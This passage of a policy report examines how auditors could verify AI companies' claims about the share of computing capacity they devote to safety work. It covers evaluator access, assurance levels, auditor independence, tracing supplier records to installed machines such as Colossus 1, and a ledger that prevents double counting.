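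Embedded evaluators have deeper access. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Compute records aren't among these exceptions, so METR can probably ask for them. The team might still not find a company-wide total, because an employee who assesses risk doesn't necessarily see the budget for every cluster. METR's access also comes from Anthropic alone and gives it no rights against Anthropic's suppliers.

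OpenAI signed agreements in November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company gives examples of what assessors could access: model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. Compute allocation isn't among the examples, but OpenAI says that access depends on what each evaluation needs.

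The four assignments are also narrow. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has four months, and OpenAI may withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. METR's work comes closest to a compute question, because one of its two assessments covers monitoring, the activity behind OpenAI's 20% overhead figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Without that access, an auditor checking a compute claim would have to negotiate for every extra set of records.

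Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots. It can demand technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation must cover the compute used to train the model, but this doesn't show how the company divides its whole fleet.

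The code of practice that accompanies the act may offer a better way to get information about the whole fleet. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to giving the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including computing resources. The Commission could plausibly ask a signatory for figures that show it does so. But the Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to the model's provider, so they don't obviously extend to a company that only rents out the machines.

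The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with certificates would gain some protection in lawsuits. Access to compute records would depend on what each body required. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it would not give auditors access to any company's compute records.

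An audit under a state law such as Illinois's SB 315 is useful for checking a compute claim only if its scope covers that claim. If auditors check a company against its own published safety plan, they can ask for compute records only when the plan promises compute. A company could avoid an audit of its claim to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety by announcing the figure in a press release and leaving it out of the plan. A clause that lets auditors examine any public claim about safety would close that gap, but they would still need a separate power to obtain supplier records.

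### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can report that a claim is accurate after reading a letter from the company or after spending a year examining its logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that would carry out such audits, so they have some interest in a large market for audits.

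The levels cover a company's safety and security in general. The table below applies them to the 20% claim of the invented Example Lab.

| Level | Compute evidence | What the auditor could conclude about the 20% | Estimated cost of a general audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements | The company has formally stated that the share is 20% | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Allocation records and samples of logs | The sampled records fit 20%, if they are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
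| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs and continuous compute accounting | The share was about 20% all quarter, unless someone compromised the monitoring or several parties colluded | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, signed reports from the hardware and short-notice site inspections | The share was about 20%, even if the company tried hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

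An AAL-1 audit is close to useless for verifying a compute claim. It can expose a lab whose documents contradict its press release, but otherwise the auditor repeats what the lab has said.

AAL-2 is a large improvement because it is the first level at which the auditor sees allocation records, though those records can still be hard to test. Brundage and colleagues define compute accounting as systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described. They think this is technically difficult, and expect that auditors at lower levels will have to take claims about compute use on trust. An AAL-2 auditor might therefore notice that the invented lab lent its safety machines to a product team in March, but only if March was in the sample and nobody had edited the records.

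An AAL-2 audit is probably good enough for a voluntary pledge. A legal minimum share needs more assurance, because floors like those AI Futures Project proposes would give a company a strong reason to mislabel development work as safety work. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, which is the wrong assumption when the company has such a reason.

AAL-3 largely drops that assumption, but its audits can miss sophisticated collusion between several parties. This matters for rented machines, because a supplier could collude with its biggest customer by producing false records. AAL-4 adds independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted compute, and checks on the hardware itself.

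Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. The shortage of people who can do the work is a more serious constraint than cost, which seems a weak reason to stop at the lower levels. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour each, the invented Example Lab's 40,000 safety accelerators would rent for about $700 million a year, so even a $5 million audit would cost less than 1% of that.

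### Who pays and appoints the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only part of the problem, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. An evaluator that accepts no payment from an AI company can also have a reason to be lenient, because it needs the company to give it access again.

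In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company. These rules are sensible, but the company still chooses its auditor. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Anthropic has compared its scheme to banking supervision, where examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a regulator sends those examiners and the bank can't replace them.

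Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms avoid depending on any one client for a material share of revenue. Other fields often cap this share at 10 or 15% of annual fees, which may be too strict for an industry with only a handful of frontier companies. At AAL-3 and above, they want the money to come from a source other than the audited company. A government could pay auditors from taxes or from a levy on all frontier companies. The levy seems better because legislators can't cut it as easily when budgets are tight, and the companies still bear the cost.

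Rotation, or changing the auditor after a fixed term, limits how friendly the auditor and the company become. But each change loses knowledge, because a new auditor may need a year to understand how the company's schedulers label jobs. Only a few organisations could take over. Rotation also doesn't stop the company from choosing a lenient auditor if it picks each successor.

If the government appoints auditors, the companies being audited don't choose them. The best evidence for this approach comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. They assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully than those whom factories had chosen and paid, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment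 changed selection, payment and checking together, it can't show how much each mattered.

The main argument against government appointment of auditors is that a government could send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked, or a lenient one to a company it favoured. Random assignment from an accredited list would reduce that risk, and an independent body could oversee the list. For a compulsory compute share, the most convincing combination is funding from a levy, random assignment and a term of several years, which gives the auditor time to learn the systems before another takes over.

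### Keeping capacity records confidential

Companies have good reasons to keep these records private. A rival could use monthly capacity figures to work out when a company is preparing a large training run, and a supplier could use them to judge how badly the company needs machines. Anthropic cites compute information as an example of commercially sensitive material it can't share publicly. Governments also worry about disclosure, because a list of sites would help a saboteur or a hostile army. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about location or capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information.

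Much of the concern about confidentiality can be addressed with a secure reading room, where the auditor works on the company's premises or on a monitored computer and takes away conclusions instead of files. This works well for compute records because an auditor mostly needs to search logs and compare totals. A company can also divide the work so that site inspectors never see the job records and the people who read those records never learn the sites' addresses. A lead auditor still has to match the records to the sites, and the public has to trust that person's report of the result.

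In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could not veto publication, but it could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

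Such a report might be enough for a safety share. Readers need the share, the unit, the period and a clear statement of what the auditor could not see. Before the audit begins, the access agreement should bar the company from redacting any of these, because a company that misses its target will have a reason to claim that the figure is too sensitive to publish.

Publishing only aggregate figures protects sites and individual projects, but readers can combine those figures to work out others that a lab may want to keep private. If the invented Example Lab reports that it dedicates 20% of its accelerators, or 40,000, to safety, anyone can work out that it has 200,000 in all. It could instead publish the share alone, give the total as a broad range, or wait a few months before publishing. The delay would matter little to the public, since the audit covers a past quarter anyway.

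Hash commitments help with records that must stay secret for now. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. A company can publish the string today and keep the file private. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the string to confirm that nobody has altered the file.

If the invented lab published a string for its job records every night, it couldn't change January's records undetected after learning of an audit in March. It should mix random data into each file first, because an outsider could otherwise guess a simple record, such as a list of machine counts, and test the guess against the published string. The method can't show that the records were true when the lab made them. If the lab labels a product job as safety work on the first night, the string will still match the false record,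 and the auditor will need the suppliers' books or the machines themselves to detect the false label.

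## Following contracts and supplier records to installed machines

An auditor can start with the AI company's contracts and follow its suppliers' records to a machine's serial number and its position in a particular building. If the records don't lead to an installed machine, the auditor has confirmed only that the company contracted for capacity, which it can't use for safety experiments until the machines are installed.

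### The companies along the way

In a long chain of contracts, an AI company rents from a cloud company, which rents some of its accelerators from a GPU landlord, a firm that owns chips and rents them out. The landlord leases space and power from a data-centre owner. The landlord bought its servers from a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which bought the accelerators from a chip maker, such as Nvidia. Many real chains are shorter because one firm plays several of these roles.

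The AI company can supply its master agreements, order forms and invoices. A master agreement sets the general terms on which two companies do business, often for years, and may not oblige the supplier to provide any chips. The order forms signed under it normally list the quantities, chip models and dates, so an auditor who receives only the master agreement should ask for them too.

A capacity reservation is an entry in the cloud company's systems that sets aside a number of machines of a given type for a customer. The company usually treats these machines as interchangeable. If a server fails, the customer's job can restart on another, so a reservation for 8,000 accelerators may not refer to the same 8,000 from one week to the next. The auditor therefore needs the company's record of which physical servers filled the reservation on particular dates.

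A GPU landlord owns the machines, so it should know their serial numbers. It has often borrowed against them too, and a lender that accepts chips as security will normally want a list of them, which the auditor can compare with the landlord's own. The landlord may not know which AI company uses the chips, because its customer is the cloud company.

The data-centre owner has the lease, the electricity contract and perhaps a rack map showing which equipment is in each cabinet. These records can show that the building has enough space and power for the claimed machines. But when a tenant installs its own servers, the owner may know little about them beyond how much electricity they use.

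Server makers can provide delivery notes and lists of the accelerators in each server. But delivered servers can still sit in a warehouse. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. The chip maker can confirm that a serial number belongs to a real chip and identify the first buyer. That buyer is often a server maker, so the chip maker's records alone may not connect the chip to an AI company.

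| Record | Who usually has it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master agreement | AI company, supplier | The general terms between the two | Whether anyone has ordered anything |
| Order form | AI company, supplier | Quantity, price and promised dates | Whether the supplier has delivered |
| Capacity reservation | Cloud company | How many machines the supplier set aside | Which machines, and whether they all worked |
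| Delivery note | Server maker, recipient | Servers reached an address on a date | Whether anyone connected them |
| Invoice and proof of payment | Both sides | Money changed hands | Whether it paid for working machines or was a deposit |
| Acceptance certificate | Both sides | The customer agreed that the machines passed their tests | Whether they are still there and still working |
| Serial-number list | Owner, server maker | Which individual accelerators the claim covers | Where they are now, and who else claims them |
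| Rack map | Operator of the site | Where each server should be | Whether the map is current |

### Matching a contract to machines

The auditor first breaks the claim into contract lines. Each line covers one purchase or rental of one chip model from one supplier, with one start date. If the lines add up to fewer accelerators than the company claimed, the unsupported difference is already an audit finding.

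For each line, the auditor then looks for an order, a delivery, a payment and an acceptance, and compares the quantities. If a company ordered 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each and accepted 900 servers, that line supports 7,200 accelerators. The dates matter just as much, because the safety share counts accelerator-hours. Machines accepted with 30 days left in a 90-day quarter count for a third of the quarter. A company that rents its accelerators may have no delivery note, but the supplier's handover notice can take its place.

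How much a payment proves depends on the contract. A deposit on an order isn't evidence that capacity was delivered or used. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Payments on these terms are decent evidence that the capacity was delivered, but not that it was used.

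So far the auditor may have worked mostly from the AI company's copies, which the company could have altered. The next step is to ask the supplier directly, which financial auditors call external confirmation. The case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why this matters. It collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion listed in its accounts as held in Asian banks in all likelihood did not exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for about three years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

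To check a compute claim, the auditor should find the supplier's contact details independently and have the supplier reply directly to the auditor. Asking the supplier to list everything it supplied to the customer in the relevant quarter works better than asking it to confirm a figure such as 50,000 accelerators. A busy clerk may sign a confirmation without checking it, but somebody has to look up the records to produce a list.

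Even a direct answer may come from a supplier that owns part of its customer and so has some reason to help the customer look good. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. Anthropic acknowledges in its own filing that such overlapping roles can create conflicting incentives, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the supplier's serial numbers with the server maker's.

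The last step is to match each serial number to a rack position. A list of serial numbers is suspect if it includes repeated entries, chips of the wrong model, or a server that the maker shipped to a different country. Once the list and the rack map agree, inspectors can use them on site.

The auditor also has to connect the machines to safety work, which supplier contracts rarely help with. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A supplier to such a company can confirm the size of the pool but not which team used it. The auditor therefore needs a file that links the machine names in the company's job records to their serial numbers.

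### Tracing Colossus 1

Anthropic's agreement to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much an outsider can learn from public records. The case is unusually favourable because both companies described the deal and both prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, which obliged them to disclose more than they otherwise might have.

Anthropic announced the deal in May in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It said it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, which would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed a price in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029,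 with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity increased. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure.

The buyer and the seller therefore agree that a deal exists and on what it cost in the spring. The number of machines is harder to determine. SpaceX's description covered two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus II. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a revised filing in which the company put the total at about 325,000 GPUs. If Colossus 1 accounts for 220,000 of them, roughly 105,000 are at Colossus II, where SpaceX was also training its own model, Grok 5. An auditor could easily identify Anthropic's machines at Colossus 1, because Anthropic rents the whole building, but somebody would have to show which machines at Colossus II are Anthropic's.

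An order form could settle this, but the agreements aren't public. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's filing for the third quarter provides some evidence of payment. It attributed 34.5% of revenue to an unnamed "Customer B", whom Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this comes to about $1.68 billion a month. By October the two companies had amended their agreements, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, probably in December. The $1.68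 billion lies between the old rate and the new one, as one would expect if capacity were arriving in stages, but we can't tell from it which machines arrived.

The best evidence that the machines exist comes from outside both companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* combines satellite images with gas turbine permits, a disclosure by the electricity provider and statements by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. It lists 230,000 Nvidia GPUs (150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s), which is close to Anthropic's figure. The breakdown by model comes from Musk, so it isn't independent of the supplier. But outsiders can observe the cooling equipment and electricity supply, which are consistent with a site that has about 340 megawatts for its computers.

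Epoch AI's timeline also shows that counting chips isn't enough to measure working capacity, because chips need cooling to run. In September 2025, its estimate of the site's capacity fell by about a quarter after satellite images showed that the operator had removed some chillers while adding cooling towers. The estimate had recovered by November. The chips may have stayed in their racks the whole time.

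Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had begun to use Colossus 1 by 1 June, because the announcement promised access within May. An auditor would ask for the acceptance certificate. Nearly all the other evidence, including the reservation, the serial numbers and the rack map, would come from SpaceX. It is the cloud provider, rents out the GPUs and, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), owns and operates both sites.

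An independent check would have to use other companies' records. Musk said in 2024 that Dell was assembling half the racks for the Memphis supercomputer and Supermicro the other half, so their delivery records would be the obvious place to look. At Colossus II, the auditor should also ask who legally owns the chips. According to press reports in October 2025, xAI, which SpaceX later acquired, was arranging for a separate investment vehicle to buy processors for that site and rent them to xAI. If that went ahead, the investment vehicle should have its own list of the machines.

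Public evidence suggests that Colossus 1 very likely holds close to 220,000 GPUs. The evidence for the other 105,000 is much weaker because it comes largely from SpaceX's description. For the capacity added by October, even the number of GPUs is unclear.

### When the contract contains no list of machines

In its May announcement, Anthropic gave a number of chips only for the Colossus 1 deal. It described its agreement with Amazon as up to 5 gigawatts, the one with Google and Broadcom as 5 gigawatts, its Microsoft deal as $30 billion of capacity, and its investment with the data-centre company Fluidstack as $50 billion. The contracts behind such announcements may have annexes with chip models and delivery schedules, and an auditor should ask for those first. If there are none, the auditor has to ask the supplier which servers it provided.

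An auditor can use a contract's megawatts to check a reported chip count, but can't determine the count from megawatts alone. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 imply about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 or H200 and about 2.1 kilowatts for each newer B200, including a share of the power used by other computer equipment. A contract for 100 megawatts might therefore mean 72,000 older GPUs or 48,000 newer ones. The 48,000 newer GPUs would provide much more computing power, equal to roughly 120,000 H100s. The auditor also needs to know whether the megawatts cover only the computers or the cooling as well. Neither conversion works for Amazon's Trainium chips, which have different power needs.

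Dollar sums are a poor guide to the number of machines. Under the terms disclosed in June, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX about $3,800 a month per GPU. Google also rents from SpaceX, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives figures of $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 each. The chips may well differ, and the fees include storage and networking. But an auditor converting Anthropic's later rate of $3.1 billion a month into machines could get about 800,000 GPUs at the lower price or about 370,000 at the higher one.

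In some contracts the supplier promises a service level, such as a number of answers per second or 99.9% availability. The supplier can meet that promise with many old chips or a few new ones, and can swap them whenever it likes, so the auditor needs the supplier's record of which servers it assigned to the service on particular dates. If the supplier assigned no servers exclusively to that service, the AI company has bought results from a shared system, and it is doubtful that the company holds any capacity it could dedicate to safety.

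If invoices show that a supplier is providing capacity but the supplier refuses to list the machines, the default rule for suppliers that refuse access applies. The auditor should add the highest plausible number of machines to the company's total. Capacity that the supplier hasn't delivered yet belongs in neither figure, however firm the contract.

### Commitments in company filings

Stock-exchange filings show that contracted capacity can far exceed installed capacity. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the first half of that year, it spent $482 million on property and equipment. Its total compute and infrastructure costs for those six months were $8.945 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing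 Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Dividing one of these sums by another doesn't give the installed share, because the leases run for years and the expenses cover six months. But an auditor can use the disclosures about leases that haven't started. Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the owner makes the equipment or building available to the tenant, and companies have to disclose significant leases that they have signed but that haven't started. The auditor can remove any claimed machines that depend on those leases. This won't catch everything, since some capacity comes through service contracts that don't count as leases.

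Published totals for Anthropic's commitments grew from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in six weeks, but they did not all measure the same thing. Observer's $518 billion came from a Reuters report on a confidential draft, and about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Forlini (2026) gave a higher figure for Fortune in October, in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That figure included $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic expects to become available between 2028 and 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK warns that this figure mixed commitments with potential spending on different terms.

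The $900.9 billion figure for Anthropic's compute commitments comes from an amended filing in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion, less than 8% of the total, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. If Anthropic ever pledged 20% of the compute it had contracted for, nearly all of the pledged compute would lie in the future.

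Suppliers' filings have the same problem, though suppliers sometimes use stricter definitions. Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But in August, SpaceX reported "contracted sales" of $14.1 billion for all its cloud agreements combined. The figure is lower because SpaceX counts only the period in which neither side can cancel, as Perera (2026) points out in *The Capital Recovery Clock*. That is a sensible way to count revenue, but an auditor still can't use it to work out how many machines were working in August.

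Payment schedules can hint at whether the machines are already installed. SpaceX's contract with Google set a deadline of 30 September for delivering the GPUs, with a reduced fee until then. Cape Fear Advisors infer that SpaceX had not yet built the capacity, because a seller with 110,000 GPUs already running would be unlikely to give up the full fee for three months. That is plausible, but SpaceX might also have had the machines and wanted them for its own models until October. Delivery notes and serial numbers would show which explanation is correct.

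Some financing deals create better evidence. Cape Fear Advisors writes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon's quarterly report mentions a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering compute. Somebody presumably has to certify each milestone before the credit is released, and an auditor should ask for those certificates.

Anthropic's newer arrangements will probably make tracing harder. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will provide land, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Observer separately reports about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancellable equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom. One company may then have the chips' serial numbers while another has the rack map, so the auditor would need both to cooperate.

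### Cloud companies as record keepers

All this would be easier if suppliers had a standing duty to keep suitable records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies and other compute providers should have this duty. They compare it with the rules that require banks to identify customers and record transactions, and airlines to keep passenger records.

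Heim and colleagues' strongest point is that the records largely exist already. A cloud company has to know how much capacity each customer used to bill them, and it can see basic technical data about its hardware. They think it could probably use this information to estimate how much compute a job consumed and to tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. For a safety claim, the billing records would be most useful for the denominator, because the cloud company has its own reasons to count every hour.

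They would help much less with the numerator. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify whether a customer ran a particular model evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data. Evaluations are a large part of what companies mean by safety work, so a cloud company's billing department won't be able to certify what share of a customer's computing went to safety.

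The idea also works less well when the AI company is its own provider, as Google is. Heim and colleagues would include internal provision so that a company can't avoid oversight by saying it isn't a customer. That seems right, but the company under audit would then be producing the records, so they would need the same checks as any other internal record. Heim and colleagues, like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight.

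In 2024 the United States seemed to be moving in this direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. It also called for anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s by the usual dense measure, so Colossus 1 would have met it.

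The Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024 and a reporting rule that September, but had finalised neither when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The customer rule was also based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. But that order was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers, and a rule limited to foreign customers would not have covered a deal between two American companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the duties to domestic customers at the frontier.

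The cluster reports would have helped an auditor more. They would have given the government a list of the largest sites and their capacity, compiled before any company had to defend the share of computing it devoted to safety. Without such a list, the auditor has to collect the same facts supplier by supplier.

### The invented lab's missing order

The hypothetical Example Lab claims 200,000 installed accelerators, including 40,000 for safety. The auditor divides the claim into four contract lines and writes to every supplier.

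| Contract line | Claimed | Delivered or handed over | Payment | Accepted | Serial numbers with rack positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, earlier orders | 76,000 | 76,000 | In full | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Owned, latest order | 4,000 | 0 | Deposit only | 0 | 0 |
| Rented from P | 70,000 | 70,000 | Monthly rent | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Rented from N | 50,000 | 50,000 | Monthly rent | 50,000 | 50,000 |
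| Total | 200,000 | 196,000 | | 196,000 | 196,000 |

The invented lab's asset register lists 4,000 accelerators that the server maker has not yet shipped. The lab has a signed order form for 500 servers with eight accelerators each, and proof that it paid a deposit. But the register contains temporary reference numbers instead of serial numbers, and the server maker tells the auditor that it will ship the servers next quarter.

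This could be an honest mistake. The fictional lab's finance department may enter equipment in the register when it places an order, and whoever prepared the safety claim may have copied the register. A mistake would affect the claim as much as fraud would, because the lab had assigned all 4,000 accelerators to safety.

Because the servers contributed no hours during the quarter, the auditor has to remove them from both the safety count and the total. This lowers the hypothetical lab's safety share to 36,000 of 196,000 accelerators, or 18.4%. If the servers had arrived and passed their tests with 30 days of the quarter left, they would have counted for a third of the period, and the share would have been 18.9%. If the lab had intended them for product development, removing them would have raised its safety share to 20.4%, because only the total would have shrunk.

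## How capacity is counted twice and how a ledger prevents it

Even when every machine in a claim has a serial number and a place in a rack, the claim can be too high because the same serial number appears in two lists. An auditor can measure double counting by subtraction:

double-counted hours = sum of the hours in all claims − hours that at least one claim covers

If one company claims 100 accelerators for 24 hours, and another claims 60 of them for 12 of those hours, the claims add up to 3,120 accelerator-hours. Only 2,400 exist, so the other 720 are double-counted.

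Double counting requires two entries for the same hours on the same machine. A lab that runs safety experiments on an accelerator in the morning and trains a product on it in the afternoon counts nothing twice if it assigns the hours correctly. A landlord can also list a machine among its assets while a tenant lists it among its leases, because both statements are true. But the machine's hours are counted twice if both credit them to their own safety claims, or if a reader adds the two lists together.

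### Two companies, one machine

Suppose a cloud company announces that it provides 5,000 accelerators for safety research, and the lab that rents them also announces 5,000 accelerators for safety. A government that adds up the industry's promises will count the same 5,000 accelerators twice and get 10,000. An auditor can often spot this from the cloud company's wording, because a company that only rents out accelerators tends to write that it "supports" or "powers" safety research without naming a team of its own that does any. The auditor can then ask who chose the jobs that ran on the accelerators. If the lab did, the hours should count for the lab.

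Two tenants can claim the same machines without knowing it. A cloud company might run a pool of 10,000 interchangeable accelerators and let one lab reserve 8,000 and another 4,000, expecting that they will rarely need everything at once. Both reservations are genuine, but together they exceed the pool by 2,000 accelerators. Neither lab's records would look wrong, so the auditor has to get every reservation on the pool from the cloud company and compare the total with the pool's size.

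Gifts of compute to safety nonprofits are harder to count because both the donor and the recipient can reasonably claim the hours, and AI Futures Project's scheme would let the donor count them towards its legal minimum. Cloud companies often give credits, which are vouchers for machine time. At $2 an hour, $1 million in credits buys 500,000 accelerator-hours. The donor might count all 500,000 on the day of the gift, while the nonprofit counts the 300,000 it uses before the credits expire. Someone who added the two figures would report 800,000 hours of safety work when only 300,000 took place. An auditor should be suspicious of any donation that the donor states in dollars with no record of hours.

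The donor and the recipient can agree in writing on which of them counts the lent machines, as long as the agreement covers both the numerator and the denominator of the safety share. Suppose a company with 1,000 accelerators uses 200 for its own safety work and lends 50 to a nonprofit for the whole quarter. If the company counts the 50, its safety share is 25% (250 of 1,000). If the nonprofit counts them, the company leaves them out of both its safety count and its total, and its share is 21.1% (200 of 950).

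### One machine, two labels

Countries can double count capacity much as landlords and tenants can. If an American company owns 50,000 accelerators in a Norwegian data centre, Norway can count them as the host and the United States can count them as the owner's home. Either figure is defensible alone, but adding them to estimate the world's safety compute counts the same accelerators twice. One sign of this problem is that one government reports the machines on its territory while another reports the machines its companies control. National chip registries would make these overlaps easier to find. For a joint pledge, having the host country count the machines seems the better default, because its inspectors can enter the building.

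Within one company, the most likely overlap is between safety and customer service. Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators and must use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety. It uses 700 to serve customers, including 60 that monitor their conversations for misuse. Another 190 do safety research, and 110 develop new models. If the company counts the 60 monitoring accelerators in both categories, it can report 70% and 25%, and a reader will assume that development gets the remaining 5% when it actually gets 11%.

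If the company has to list every purpose, the figures add up to 106%, which reveals the overlap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar test, in which declared uses should ideally add up to 100% of the compute a company used. But a total of 100% doesn't prove the company counted correctly. If 60 of the 110 development machines had been idle and the company had left them off the list, the same double count would have produced exactly 100%.

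AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish their safety work might settle in practice whether monitoring counts as safety work. A company could hardly publish the results of monitoring private conversations, so the hours spent on that monitoring would probably fit better under customer service, although researchers could ask the auditors to approve redactions.

Finally, companies can announce the same expansion several times. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced up to 4.5 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity. In September OpenAI announced five new sites, several of them for the July capacity, and put its planned total at nearly 7 gigawatts. A day earlier, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, some of which could go into the same buildings. Adding the three figures gives more than 21 gigawatts, but this counts the 4.5 gigawatts twice because the 7 already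 includes them. When announcements share a partner, a site or a delivery date, the auditor should treat them as one expansion until separate order forms show otherwise.

### The capacity ledger

A capacity ledger is a record that assigns each accelerator, for each period, to one claimant and one purpose. It needs nine fields.

| Field | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Device identifier | The chip maker's serial number |
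| Site | The building, hall and rack position |
| Owner | The company with legal title to the machine |
| Holder | The company entitled to run jobs on it, at the end of any chain of rentals |
| Claimant | The one company whose figures include these hours |
| Purpose | One item from a fixed list, such as safety research, monitoring, customer service or development |
| Start | The date and hour when all of the above became true |
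| End | The date and hour when any of it stopped being true |
| Evidence | The contract, supplier list or log behind the line |

By default, the claimant is whoever holds the hours, so a landlord can't claim its tenant's hours. Only a documented gift should change this, and the donor then counts the hours in both its total and its safety figure. Without that limit, a lab could raise its safety share by signing its product machines over to a friendly partner. For a pledge between governments, a country can be the claimant.

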